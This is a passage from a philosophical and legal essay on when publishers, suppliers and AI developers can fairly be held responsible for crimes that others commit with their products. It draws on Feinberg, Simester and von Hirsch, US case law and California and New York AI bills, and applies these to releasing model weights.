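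These limits answer part of the objection. A reason to restrict something may not be enough to justify restricting it, and most of the frightening examples fail once we ask whether the law would work and what burdens it would impose. But suppose that begging did attract robbers, and that nothing else kept them away. Feinberg's formula would then support removing the beggar, and it doesn't explain why he should bear the burden of preventing other people's crimes. Andreas von Hirsch (2014), in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*, makes a similar point about Bernard Harcourt's argument that claims of long-term harm could justify a very wide range of prohibitions. Von Hirsch thinks Harcourt overlooked the possibility of adding limits on whom the state can fairly hold responsible.

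### Feinberg's rules for risk

Nobody knows in advance whether a particular lock guide will lead to a burglary, so a legislature has to decide on the basis of risk. Feinberg devoted the last two chapters of *Harm to Others* to "mediating maxims", his supplementary rules for applying the harm principle to complicated facts, and several of these rules deal with risk.

The first concerns gravity and probability. The graver a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before the state may prohibit conduct that threatens it, and a more likely harm need not be as grave. Together they determine the size of the risk, and the larger the risk, the less reasonable it is to run it.

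Feinberg also weighs the value of the conduct against its danger. The more useful a dangerous activity is to the person doing it and to everybody else, the more reasonable it is to accept the danger, and the weaker the case for prohibiting the activity. An ambulance driver may take a corner at a speed that would be reckless for someone on an ordinary errand. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would accept risks up to the point of clear and present danger.

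Under the formula itself, even a large and unreasonable risk doesn't justify a criminal law if some other measure would reduce the risk equally well without doing more harm to other values. For example, if a manufacturer can cheaply replace a bad lock, the case for prosecuting people who explain why it is bad is weaker.

Feinberg also had rules for weighing conflicting interests. An interest counts for more if it is vital to the person's other interests, if other people's interests reinforce it, and if it is morally decent in itself. A householder's interest in staying alive ranks high on all three. A burglar's interest in getting through her door would count for very little, so a legislature can ignore it when estimating what people would lose from a ban. The interests of the hobbyists and the people who are locked out would still count in full.

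A legislator can use these rules to work out which way each fact should move her, but not how far, and they provide no common unit for comparing burglaries with the usefulness of a guide. Feinberg acknowledged that with the maxims added, the harm principle is no longer an empty ideal, but it loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality". Two people can both accept his rules and understand them correctly, yet still disagree about a publication.

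### Imitators, suppliers and accomplices

Feinberg came closest to the case of a publisher when he discussed imitative harms, which people do by copying what they have read or watched, as when a viewer copies a robbery from a film. According to von Hirsch, Feinberg thought the state might prohibit depictions of violence if their authors intended the violence that followed, or contributed to it recklessly or negligently. Von Hirsch complains that, apart from these states of mind, Feinberg gave no account of when an imitator's crime can fairly count against an author.

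Feinberg had no separate doctrine of accessory harm, so we have to piece together his view of people who help others commit crimes from his views on causation, fault and risk. On his view of causation, the criminal's free choice doesn't automatically excuse a helper, but because guilt can't pass from one person to another, a helper is guilty only if he is at fault for something he did himself.

The easiest case is an instigator who urges a particular burglar to rob a particular house, because he intends the harm. Lending the burglar a crowbar after hearing his plans is nearly as easy to judge. The lender may not care whether the burglary succeeds, but he knows what the crowbar is for and can refuse to lend it without inconveniencing anybody else. In both cases, Feinberg's test of fault gives the answer most people would expect.

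A supplier who deals with the public is harder to judge. He rarely intends harm, so the question is usually whether he was reckless or negligent. Negligence means taking a risk that a reasonable person would not take. To decide whether the risk was reasonable, a court or legislature must consider how grave and how likely the misuse was, how useful the product is and what precautions the supplier could have taken. Feinberg's rules for risk use the same considerations. So the narrow version requires fault, but judging whether a publisher who wishes nobody harm is at fault involves much the same weighing as the broad version does.

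The two versions can still give different results. A locksmith who published his guide carefully, for good reasons, may have taken no unreasonable risk. If so, he harmed nobody on Feinberg's account, and the narrow version gives no reason to restrict him. If a burglary ring later turns out to depend on the guide, a legislature that accepts the broad version can act without finding that he was ever at fault.

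Guns are a more common example of a product that only some of its owners misuse. Most gun owners never shoot anyone, and a dealer usually can't tell which customer will. Yet if enough people own guns, some will use them to kill. Feinberg recommended practical rules for activities that produce harm in the aggregate, rather than blanket permission or blanket prohibition. For guns, that suggests something like a licensing system that checks buyers and refuses people with a record of violence. Its burden would fall mostly on the few buyers who are most likely to do harm. Justifying a complete ban would require evidence that checks don't work, or that peaceful owners would lose almost nothing by giving up their guns.

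Feinberg addressed an actual dispute over publications and third-party violence when he discussed pornography. Some feminists argued that pornography incites men to rape. Feinberg accepted that better evidence might one day justify criminal prohibitions under the harm principle, but he doubted simple causal explanations of male sexual violence and did not think the evidence was good enough yet. He concluded that where pornography is neither a nuisance nor a threat to women's safety, "it can be none of the state's proper business".

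Feinberg didn't treat the rapist's free choice as a complete defense for the pornographer. This puts him at odds with Scanlon's Millian Principle, because he would count harm that a publication causes by persuading people, if the evidence was good enough. He was content to leave material legal while the evidence remained poor.

The evidence about a recipe is usually better, as with the annotated guide in the burglar's bag, but even then the police may not know whether he would have found another guide without that one.

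### A recipe and a model under the rules

Under Feinberg's rules, the case for banning the lock guide is fairly weak. Burglary is a serious harm but seldom a catastrophic one, and few of the guide's readers are burglars. The guide helps people who have lost their keys and shows everyone else that the lock is bad. There are also other ways to reduce the risk, such as selling better locks. A legislature could justify a ban only in unusual circumstances, for instance if the guide explained how to open one particular lock that was used on every medicine cabinet in the country and that nobody could replace for a year.

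The case for allowing publication of Scanlon's recipe for making nerve gas in a kitchen is weak. The harm is so grave that even a very low probability of misuse is enough to justify stopping it, and the probability isn't even very low if thousands of people read a recipe that anyone can follow. Hardly anybody needs to make nerve gas at home, chemists who study it can share what they know with each other, and better locks won't protect a crowded train. The broad version allows the state to stop publication. The narrow version probably does too, because it's hard to imagine someone posting the recipe publicly without being at least negligent.

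Most disputed publications lie between these two. Suppose a laboratory finds a change that makes an animal virus spread more easily. Publishing the method could help other scientists prepare a vaccine, but it could also help someone start an epidemic. An epidemic is so serious that even a small probability of one favors restriction. But the research could also save lives, depending on events that may not happen, such as the same change arising in nature. The rules provide no way to compare a small chance of causing an epidemic with a small chance of stopping one. The comparison between means is more helpful here, because the laboratory might be able to send the method to vaccine researchers and publish only the warning.

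The same rules apply to a developer who wants to release the weights of an AI model. If the worst anyone could do with the model is write annoying advertisements, the case for restricting it is weak. If it could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the possible harm is serious enough that even a small probability matters. At least one person is more likely to try if many people can download the model, but they would also need equipment and skill that it can't supply, which makes them less likely to succeed.

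A model's value is harder to estimate than a recipe's, because people use the same model to translate letters, write software and study chemistry. Before weighing these uses against the danger of the weapon, a legislature should ask how much of their value would remain if the developer hosted the model instead of releasing it, or removed the dangerous ability before release. If nearly all of it would remain, the general usefulness of AI is a poor reason to accept the risk. But if hosting would shut out hospitals that can't send their records elsewhere, that loss counts against a restriction.

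Feinberg's rules also leave open what to do when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. He was willing to wait for better evidence about pornography. Waiting risks relatively little in that case, because a state that later finds convincing evidence can still restrict what publishers sell. A developer who has released a model's weights can't take them back, so a restriction may be useless by the time there is good evidence of misuse. This is a reason to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is very grave. But applying that rule to everything irreversible would be dangerous, since no one can unpublish a pamphlet either, and officials can always imagine a disaster that might follow from one. Feinberg left legislators to decide how weak the evidence may be and how grave the harm must be to make up for it.

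## When is it fair to make a publisher answer for a stranger's crime?

Feinberg's rules help a legislature judge how large a risk is, but they don't explain why the burden of stopping burglars should fall on the locksmith. The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch took up that problem in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) and developed his answer with Andrew Simester in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). They argued that before the state punishes one person for what a stranger may do, the harm must be foreseeable and there must also be a reason why the first person can justly be made to answer for the stranger's choice. This second requirement is called fair imputation.

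### A share in the stranger's choice

Von Hirsch used the term "remote harms" for several different things. Duff and Marshall illustrate the kind that matters for publishers with someone who leaves a gun and its ammunition in a parked car. This leads to harm only if somebody else breaks in, takes the gun and decides to use it.

Simester and von Hirsch start from a way of weighing harms much like Feinberg's, as Ferzan (2013) explains in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, a review of their book. The legislature weighs the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of freedom, then checks that a ban would not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression. Simester and von Hirsch think this method is flawed because it treats freedom only as something to be weighed and doesn't fix its weight. If lock guides led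 to enough burglaries, the harm would outweigh the locksmith's freedom.

They therefore add a condition that applies no matter how many burglaries follow. In their view, people have a right to have the state treat them as separate individuals, each responsible for the consequences of his own actions. The burglar's crime counts against the locksmith only if the locksmith has some "normative involvement" in it, which roughly means that he has associated himself with the burglar's choice. Urging the burglar on, assisting him or advising him counts as involvement, but merely behaving in a way that the burglar copies does not.

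Simester and von Hirsch propose a "core function" test for products. A military flamethrower, unlike a car, has no legitimate uses, so whoever supplies one to the public expresses support for what people will do with it. In borderline cases, they want the law to require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use. The test resembles Mill's view that the state could ban a poison if people bought it only for murder.

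The lock guide passes the test, because opening locks is mostly an innocent activity. But if the locksmith adds chapters on choosing houses whose owners are away and on leaving no fingerprints, he is advising burglars on how to commit burglary, even though the diagrams are the same and perhaps no more burglars will read them. Simester and von Hirsch can explain why this version seems so much worse, which is hard to do by looking only at how many burglaries each version causes.

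### Endangerment as the publisher's own wrong

A careless publisher might deserve blame even if he has no sympathy with anyone's crime. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff provides terms for this view by distinguishing attacking someone's interests from endangering them. An attacker intends the harm, so his action fails if the harm doesn't occur, whereas someone who merely endangers others may be relieved when nothing happens. He still did wrong by caring too little about them, either in taking the risk or in not noticing it.

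Most of Duff's examples involve direct dangers, with no second wrongdoer. Counting other people's likely crimes among the dangers we should watch for is a further step. Duff and Marshall think the owner of the gun in the car may have a civic responsibility to watch for such crimes, especially if fellow citizens owe one another special duties. If he does, he can be made to answer for taking the risk that somebody would steal the gun, whether or not he wanted anyone to have it.

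Ferzan also favors this approach. She borrows examples from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who denies that anyone is free to send a jogger across Central Park at night for a pack of cigarettes, or to stack flax beside a railroad whose engines throw sparks. The person who wants the cigarettes doesn't share a mugger's aims, but if he knows the danger and has no good reason for ignoring it, it's hard to see why the mugger's free choice should excuse him. Ferzan concludes that urging, advising or assisting a crime may be enough to make someone answer for it, but that Simester and von Hirsch haven't shown that these are the only grounds. They also accept that taking an unreasonable risk can be a wrong, so deciding which risks are unreasonable still requires the weighing they tried to avoid.

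On the endangerment view, a publisher answers only for his own carelessness, unlike an accomplice to burglary, who shares the burglar's guilt and may share his sentence. The publisher is just as careless if, by luck, no reader misuses the guide. American and English law, as Duff describes them, have no general crime of endangering property. But the Model Penal Code, an influential draft that many American states have copied in part, includes an offense of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. That offense might cover someone who posts a recipe for nerve gas, but not the locksmith, whose guide endangers property.

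The weakness of this view is its vagueness. Duff and Marshall concede that a bare duty not to make crime too easy would leave people with little idea of what they may do, which is one reason they prefer detailed regulations about who may own a gun and how to store it. Ferzan admits that in asking which risks are unjustified she has only "relocated the question". Andrew Cornford, in *Indirect Crimes*, identifies a problem that careful drafting can't remove. If the law punishes people for contributing to others' wrongs, their freedom to do valuable things depends on whether strangers behave. Honest hobbyists would lose the lock guide because of burglars they have never met. Cornford still agrees that other people's likely actions are relevant to what we ought to do, and he thinks this problem counts against some laws of this kind but not all of them.

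Both views would allow the lock guide and condemn the nerve gas recipe. They disagree about cases like the laboratory's paper on how an animal virus could spread more easily. Its core function is to help scientists prepare for an epidemic, so Simester and von Hirsch would not impute a terrorist's attack to its authors unless the authors intended it, however many people might die. On the endangerment view, the authors still have to show that publishing the full method was worth the risk. That seems the better result, because Simester and von Hirsch's test ignores how bad a rare misuse would be, and here it could be an epidemic. But their test better explains why the authors shouldn't go to prison for murder.

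### Wanting it, knowing it and risking it

Suppose the locksmith posts his guide to help a gang rob houses because it has promised him a share of the takings. He wants the burglaries to succeed, and on either view he answers for them. Now suppose he has no deal with the gang, but the police have told him it will use the guide tonight, and he posts it anyway for his other readers. He knows about the crime but doesn't want it. More often, a locksmith only knows that some reader might be a burglar, and he is reckless if he posts the guide when that risk is unreasonable. If he never thought about burglars but should have, he is negligent.

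Simester and von Hirsch would hold the first locksmith responsible and excuse the one who only took a risk. The locksmith who knows about tonight's burglary is harder to classify, because he knowingly helps the gang, but with a guide whose main use is innocent. On the endangerment view, his state of mind matters less than whether he had a good enough reason to post the guide that night. He probably had no such reason, since he could have waited until morning.

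American criminal law usually makes someone an accomplice only if his purpose was to help the crime succeed. Ferzan suspects that lawyers fear a broader rule would make us all responsible for one another's conduct. Two cases she cites show how differently courts can treat someone who knowingly helps with a crime. In *State v. Gladstone* (1970), a man told a would-be buyer where to find someone who might sell him marijuana, and drew him a map. Washington's supreme court overturned his conviction for aiding the sale because no evidence connected him with the seller. In *United States v. Fountain* (1985), an inmate let another prisoner take a knife from his waistband, and the other man used it to kill a guard. Judge Richard Posner upheld the helper's conviction because he held that knowledge is enough when the crime is as grave as murder. He thought a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a dress to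 a prostitute should be treated differently, partly because she could easily buy one from someone who didn't know her occupation.

Some states have made facilitation a separate and lesser crime. In New York, people commit it if they believe they are probably helping someone who intends a crime, provide the means or opportunity, and in fact help that person commit a felony. This lets the law punish a helper without treating them as a murderer, but it requires a belief about a particular person.

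Publishers seldom know which reader will commit a crime. A locksmith who writes for five thousand readers may be almost certain that one of them will commit a burglary, but have no idea which. If that counted as knowingly assisting a burglar, car makers would be accomplices to bank robberies, since they can be quite sure that somebody will use one of their cars to get away. American courts have repeatedly had to decide what legal weight to give this kind of statistical knowledge.

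### A rally and a murder manual

Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed armed men in hoods around a burning cross. In it, Brandenburg said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

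In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed Brandenburg's conviction. It held that a state may not punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The Ohio law did not distinguish between teaching that violence is sometimes right and preparing a group to commit it. Like Mill's corn dealer example, the Court's test requires immediate danger, but it also requires the speaker to intend the lawbreaking, so an orator who stirred up Mill's mob through carelessness might escape punishment.

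Instructions hardly ever count as incitement under this test, so if the test applies to instructions, their publishers are protected from liability whatever they intended. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit decided in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) that the test doesn't apply to instructions.

In 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse at the family's home in Maryland. The boy's father had hired Perry so that he could inherit the boy's injury settlement. Perry had ordered *Hit Man* from its publisher, Paladin Press, and closely followed many of its instructions, including advice about the weapon and how to alter it. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

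To get a ruling on free speech before any trial, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had marketed the book to criminals as well as others, that it knew and intended that some of them would use it to commit murder for hire, and that the book had helped Perry. It argued that the First Amendment still protected it. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court did not. The appeals court reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects people who advocate lawbreaking in the abstract, whereas *Hit Man* gave detailed instructions, and that a state may punish people for aiding a crime with words as it may for aiding it in other ways. Paladin settled with the families in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

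The concessions make the case less useful than its facts suggest, because almost no publisher would admit in court to intending murder. But the judges said a jury could have inferred the intent without an admission, from the book's stated purpose, the way Paladin promoted it and the lack of any other obvious use for it. They also thought a jury could rarely draw that inference about a news report, a novel or a film, even if somebody copied a crime from one.

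The families' case against Paladin rested on the publisher's purpose. Probably few of the book's buyers were killers, so Paladin would have had a fair defense if the number of murderous readers had mattered. Simester and von Hirsch would approve of this focus on purpose, because a publisher who wants killers to use his book has associated himself with their choice, even if most of his customers only daydream about killing.

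### Services and products for everybody

Most suppliers of things that criminals use do not intend to help them commit crimes. On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family said that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their sites, that their algorithms recommended ISIS's posts to users likely to be interested, and that they had done too little to remove those posts.

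The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong to help it succeed. The companies offered ISIS what they offered everyone, and their algorithms matched posts with users regardless of the posts' content. The family alleged no particular link between the sites and the Reina attack. At most, the companies had failed to stop ISIS from using them, and a failure to act isn't assistance unless the law imposes a duty to act. Thomas wrote that a supplier could still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous.

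Mexico's government made a similar argument about guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). A federal law shields American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but it has an exception for makers who knowingly break the law on selling guns. Mexico tried to use that exception, alleging that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels, and that they designed some models to appeal to cartel members.

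Justice Elena Kagan, again for a unanimous Court, accepted that the makers may well have known that some dealers sold guns illegally. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the makers had helped with. The makers sold to the rogue dealers on the same terms as to everyone else, mostly through distributors, and the designs Mexico complained of also appealed to law-abiding buyers. Kagan thought the makers might have done more to police the dealers, but she distinguished indifference to crime from wanting it to succeed.

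Cox Communications, an internet provider, knew much more about misuse than the gun makers and social media companies, which knew of it only in general. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center (2026), a monitoring company sent Cox notices linking its subscribers' connections to more than 160,000 apparent copyright violations, such as illegal music sharing. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but Sony and other music companies thought it should have done more, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit threw out that sum but agreed that Cox was liable for its users' infringement. According to the National Law Review's summary, the court reasoned that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe is enough for liability.

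The Supreme Court disagreed in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a supplier shares responsibility for someone else's infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Cox did neither, because it sold ordinary internet access and discouraged illegal copying. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the majority had narrowed liability too far, but Sotomayor wrote that the facts did not show the necessary intent, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

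Copying songs is a much smaller wrong than murder, and *Cox* interprets copyright law rather than criminal law. The result is still striking for publishers, because Cox had been told which accounts were involved and could have cut them off. If that isn't enough to make Cox liable, a publisher who has merely read that criminals like his product has little to fear from this kind of lawsuit.

### What made Paladin different

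Paladin and Cox both supplied something that wrongdoers used, and both knew that some of their customers were wrongdoers. Paladin's position was worse because it had conceded that it wanted criminals to use its book, and the book had little other practical use. Cox had made no such concession, and an internet connection has many other uses. In these cases, the courts required signs that the supplier was trying to serve the criminal, not just that its product was useful to him.

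How a supplier treats one customer can also reveal its purpose. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could need and offered discounts on large orders. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction for conspiring with him. Thomas cited the case in *Taamneh* as an example of a supplier that could be held liable. Someone who posts a file for anybody to download never sees a suspicious order like this, whereas a company that hosts an AI model might.

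The two routes to liability in *Cox* closely resemble what Simester and von Hirsch proposed fifteen years earlier. Inducing an infringement is a way of urging it, and a service tailored to infringement has a wrongful core function. So American courts mostly apply something like fair imputation when they ask whether a supplier shares in a crime.

These cases do not show that American law rejects the endangerment view. In *Taamneh*, the companies' inaction did not count as assistance partly because no law required them to act. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that when Congress intends to make people liable for others' wrongs, it usually says so expressly. The gun makers had a special legal protection that most industries lack. A legislature can still require suppliers to take precautions, and a supplier that fails to will then answer for breaking that rule.

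### "Materially enabled" and "materially contribute"

California's legislature tried this for AI in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered "critical harms" that an advanced AI model had "caused or materially enabled", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A model materially enables an attack when someone uses its help to carry out the attack, so the bill included harms that depend on another person's choice.

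An early version of the bill would have made a developer either certify that its model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or take precautions against misuse. Lawfare pointed out that a developer probably couldn't take such precautions after releasing the weights, so the bill would have prevented open release only of models that the developer couldn't certify as safe enough. The final version required reasonable care and forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A developer could violate it without wanting an attack or knowing who would carry it out. The bill therefore followed the endangerment view, which holds the developer responsible for its own carelessness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

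A year later, he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model might do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and must report serious safety incidents. They can be penalized for failing to publish or report, making false statements about the risks, or breaking their own published commitments, but the law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model.

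"Contribute" is perhaps a looser word than "enable". If a burglar's old crowbar would have worked, someone who lends him a slightly better one contributes to the burglary without enabling it. Neither text defines "materially", so a court would have to decide how much help is enough. But the vagueness of "contribute" is easier to accept because it appears in the law that requires less of developers. Both texts also exclude harm from information that people could readily get elsewhere.

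SB 53's phrase about material contribution also appears in copyright law. Before *Cox*, some American courts held people responsible for an infringement if they knew about it and materially contributed to it, a formula quoted in Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) says the Court seems to have rejected that standard. This doesn't undermine SB 53, which uses the phrase to describe the kind of disaster a developer has to consider beforehand, whereas in the copyright cases a material contribution helped make someone liable for another person's wrong. A developer that has considered such disasters and published the results doesn't become an accomplice if a terrorist later uses its model.

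New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version returned to "caused or materially enabled" and explicitly addressed intervening choices. A harm inflicted by another person would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The clause doesn't mention purpose or knowledge, so it too follows the endangerment view. But "probable" could protect developers considerably. If a million people download a model, an attack by at least one of them might be likely, but an attack by any particular person is very unlikely. The clause doesn't settle which a court should consider. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to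 rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, so California's milder approach seems to have become the model.

### Are the weights speech?

Publishers of AI models might have another defense if model weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but Rozenshtein thinks they generally don't. Lawyers who disagree rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a mathematics student won the right to publish encryption software. But the appeals court's reasoning covered only source code, which people can read. Rozenshtein also quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works but doesn't turn the padlock into speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

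Michel Paradis takes nearly the opposite view. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he argues that a language model's weights are data that encode a huge collection of human writing, which its developers selected with some care. The Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's speech, and he argues that this protection applies even though nobody can read the weights directly, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. He concludes that laws aimed at such models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

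The comparison with the disc is weaker than it looks, because a disc plays back a recorded song, whereas a model can produce text that its developer never saw and would reject. But Paradis has a point about selection, because a developer who trains a model only on one party's broadcasts has made an editorial choice. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as unsettled and recommends that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections regardless.

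The dispute matters less for lawsuits over a stranger's crime than for laws that require precautions. A developer that wants terrorists to use its model could face liability even if weights are speech, as Paladin did. If the developer is merely indifferent, it probably wouldn't count as their accomplice even if weights are only a product, just as the gun makers didn't. Strict scrutiny could make the difference for a law that restricts a release because the risk is unreasonable, without any proof of bad purpose. Paradis himself doesn't think every such law would fail, and he accepts that existing doctrine supports laws to stop AI systems from generating instructions for murder for hire.

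## Does releasing model weights cause harm or only enable it?

California's vetoed bill covered disasters that an AI model had "caused or materially enabled", and treated causing and enabling alike. Many moral philosophers think the two differ, but they disagree about whether enabling harm is more like doing it or merely allowing it. Their examples mostly involve runaway carts and falling bodies rather than files that anyone can download.

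### Doing, allowing and enabling

Suppose John pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Tom. John has done harm. If the cart was already rolling and John could have stopped it with a rock but didn't, he has only allowed harm. Doing harm is usually thought harder to justify than allowing it. As Barry, Lindauer and Øverland point out in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), we may not break a stranger's arm to save our own, but letting it break to save our own seems more acceptable.

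Now suppose a rock in the cart's path would stop it, but John takes the rock away. Unlike the bystander, he acted, but he didn't set the cart rolling. Philosophers call this enabling harm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the English philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished between starting a harmful sequence of events, keeping it going, removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and failing to stop it. She counted the first two as doing harm and the last two as only allowing it. She reasoned that our rights against interference are usually stronger than our rights to help, and that interfering with someone means starting a new sequence, which removing a barrier doesn't do.

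Rickless (2011), in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, also treats enabling harm as morally equivalent to allowing it. In one apparent counterexample, a person leaps from a burning building toward a firefighter's net and an enemy pulls the net away, which looks like a clear case of doing harm. Rickless answers that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. He thinks that if a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, we should judge it as we judge letting one person die.

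Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, thinks letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing him because the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help, and because the alternative is to interfere with the agent. Some killings share these features, and Kamm thinks those are morally equivalent to letting die. The enemy at the fire can't appeal to this argument, since the falling man was not relying on the enemy's help.

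Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as distinct from both doing and allowing it. As Woollard (2019) explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, they ask whether the agent is relevant to the harm because of something she did, and whether a complete causal process links that act to the harm. Pushing the cart meets both conditions, and failing to block it meets neither. Removing the rock that would have stopped it meets only the first, because no complete causal process runs from John's hand through the cart to Tom.

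Barry and Øverland also rank enabling between doing and allowing. If John had stayed at home, Tom would have been fine in the cases where John pushed the cart or removed the rock, but not in the case where he merely watched. They call what John does in the first two cases "giving rise to cost", and think people should bear more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm. They ask most of people who do harm, who have more control than enablers over whether they give rise to cost.

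Other philosophers, such as Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett, count removing a barrier as doing harm, because the harm results from an action. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, which gives this view some support. If removing the barrier only allowed harm, it would be hard to explain why shooting someone counts as killing him.

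### Removing an obstacle and supplying a means

A publisher usually enables harm by giving someone else the means to do it, rather than by removing an obstacle. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, treats both as enabling. A rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship enables the regime to terrorize its people, and he calls knowingly providing others with the means of doing harm "a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm". Rickless defines enabling only as withdrawing an obstacle to a sequence that has already begun, which excludes the arms sale.

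The cart was already rolling when John took the rock away, so Foot and Rickless think he only let the harm through. When someone supplies a means, there may be no danger yet, because the person who will misuse it may not have thought of the crime. Rickless says that someone who opens the trapdoor under a man with a noose around his neck does harm, since nothing was threatening the man before. The misuser still starts the attack, not the publisher, but the argument for treating enabling as allowing is much weaker when no threat exists yet.

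A lock guide arguably removes an obstacle, the burglar's ignorance, if he had already picked out a house, but not if he got the idea from the guide. In an example of Woollard's, a boulder is rolling toward Victor, and Bob drives away a parked car that would have stopped it. She thinks Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but only allows harm if it is Bob's own. A householder owns her lock but has no claim on a burglar's ignorance, so on this view breaking the lock for him seems to wrong her more directly than teaching him to open it.

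Kamm's reasons for leniency don't help the developer much. If an attacker uses a model to disable a hospital's computers, the patients lose safety that they didn't owe to the model's developer. They might have been safe if the developer had never existed. The developer probably fits best in Barry and Øverland's middle category, at least when no other model would have served the attacker as well.

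### How people judge the three

Barry and colleagues tested whether ordinary people recognize this middle category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one of eight stories about John, Tom and the cart, so 30 people judged each story. In half of the stories, John knew Tom would be hurt and could have avoided it without much sacrifice. In the others, he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

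In one experiment, one group of participants had to say whether John did harm or allowed it. A second group could also choose "enabling harm". A third group rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom. Each cell below lists the result when John knew, then the result when he couldn't have known.

| What John does | Chose "allowing" over "doing" | Chose "enabling" from all three | Should compensate Tom (1–7) |
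|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 17% / 43% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
| Fails to block the cart | 90% / 93% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |
| Puts a rock in the way of Tom's escape | 40% / 60% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |
| Removes a rock that would stop the cart | 37% / 80% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |

When participants had only two labels to choose from, they were more divided about the stories involving obstacles than about those in which John knowingly pushed the cart or in which he failed to block it. Once they could choose "enabling", it became the most common answer for the obstacle stories, though when John knowingly removed the rock, only one more participant chose "enabling" than "doing".

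The compensation ratings are more useful for thinking about publishers. When John knew what would happen, participants held him to nearly the same standard for creating or removing an obstacle as for pushing the cart. When he couldn't have known, they treated him like someone who had merely failed to help. So people seem to treat enabling as closer to doing or closer to allowing depending on what the person knew and how easily he could have acted differently. The experiment can't separate those two factors, because whenever John knew about the harm, he could also have easily avoided it.

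Participants also labeled the same push of the cart differently depending on whether John was innocent or guilty. More than half said that he enabled harm in the innocent version. People seem to choose the label partly by deciding how much to blame him, so using their label as evidence of how much blame he deserves would be circular.

None of the stories includes a second person who chooses to hurt Tom, or anyone who supplies the means to hurt him. If participants had read about an arms dealer, they might have blamed the buyer and excused the dealer, or judged the dealer more harshly than John. The numbers are therefore only indirect evidence about publishing a model.

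### Which way do the features of a release point?

A burglar who reads a guide to picking locks still has to buy the tools and open the lock himself. But once someone runs a model's weights, the model can write an attack program, try it, read the error message and try again. Releasing weights is therefore closer to causing harm than publishing the guide is, because the misuser does less of the work that harms the victim.

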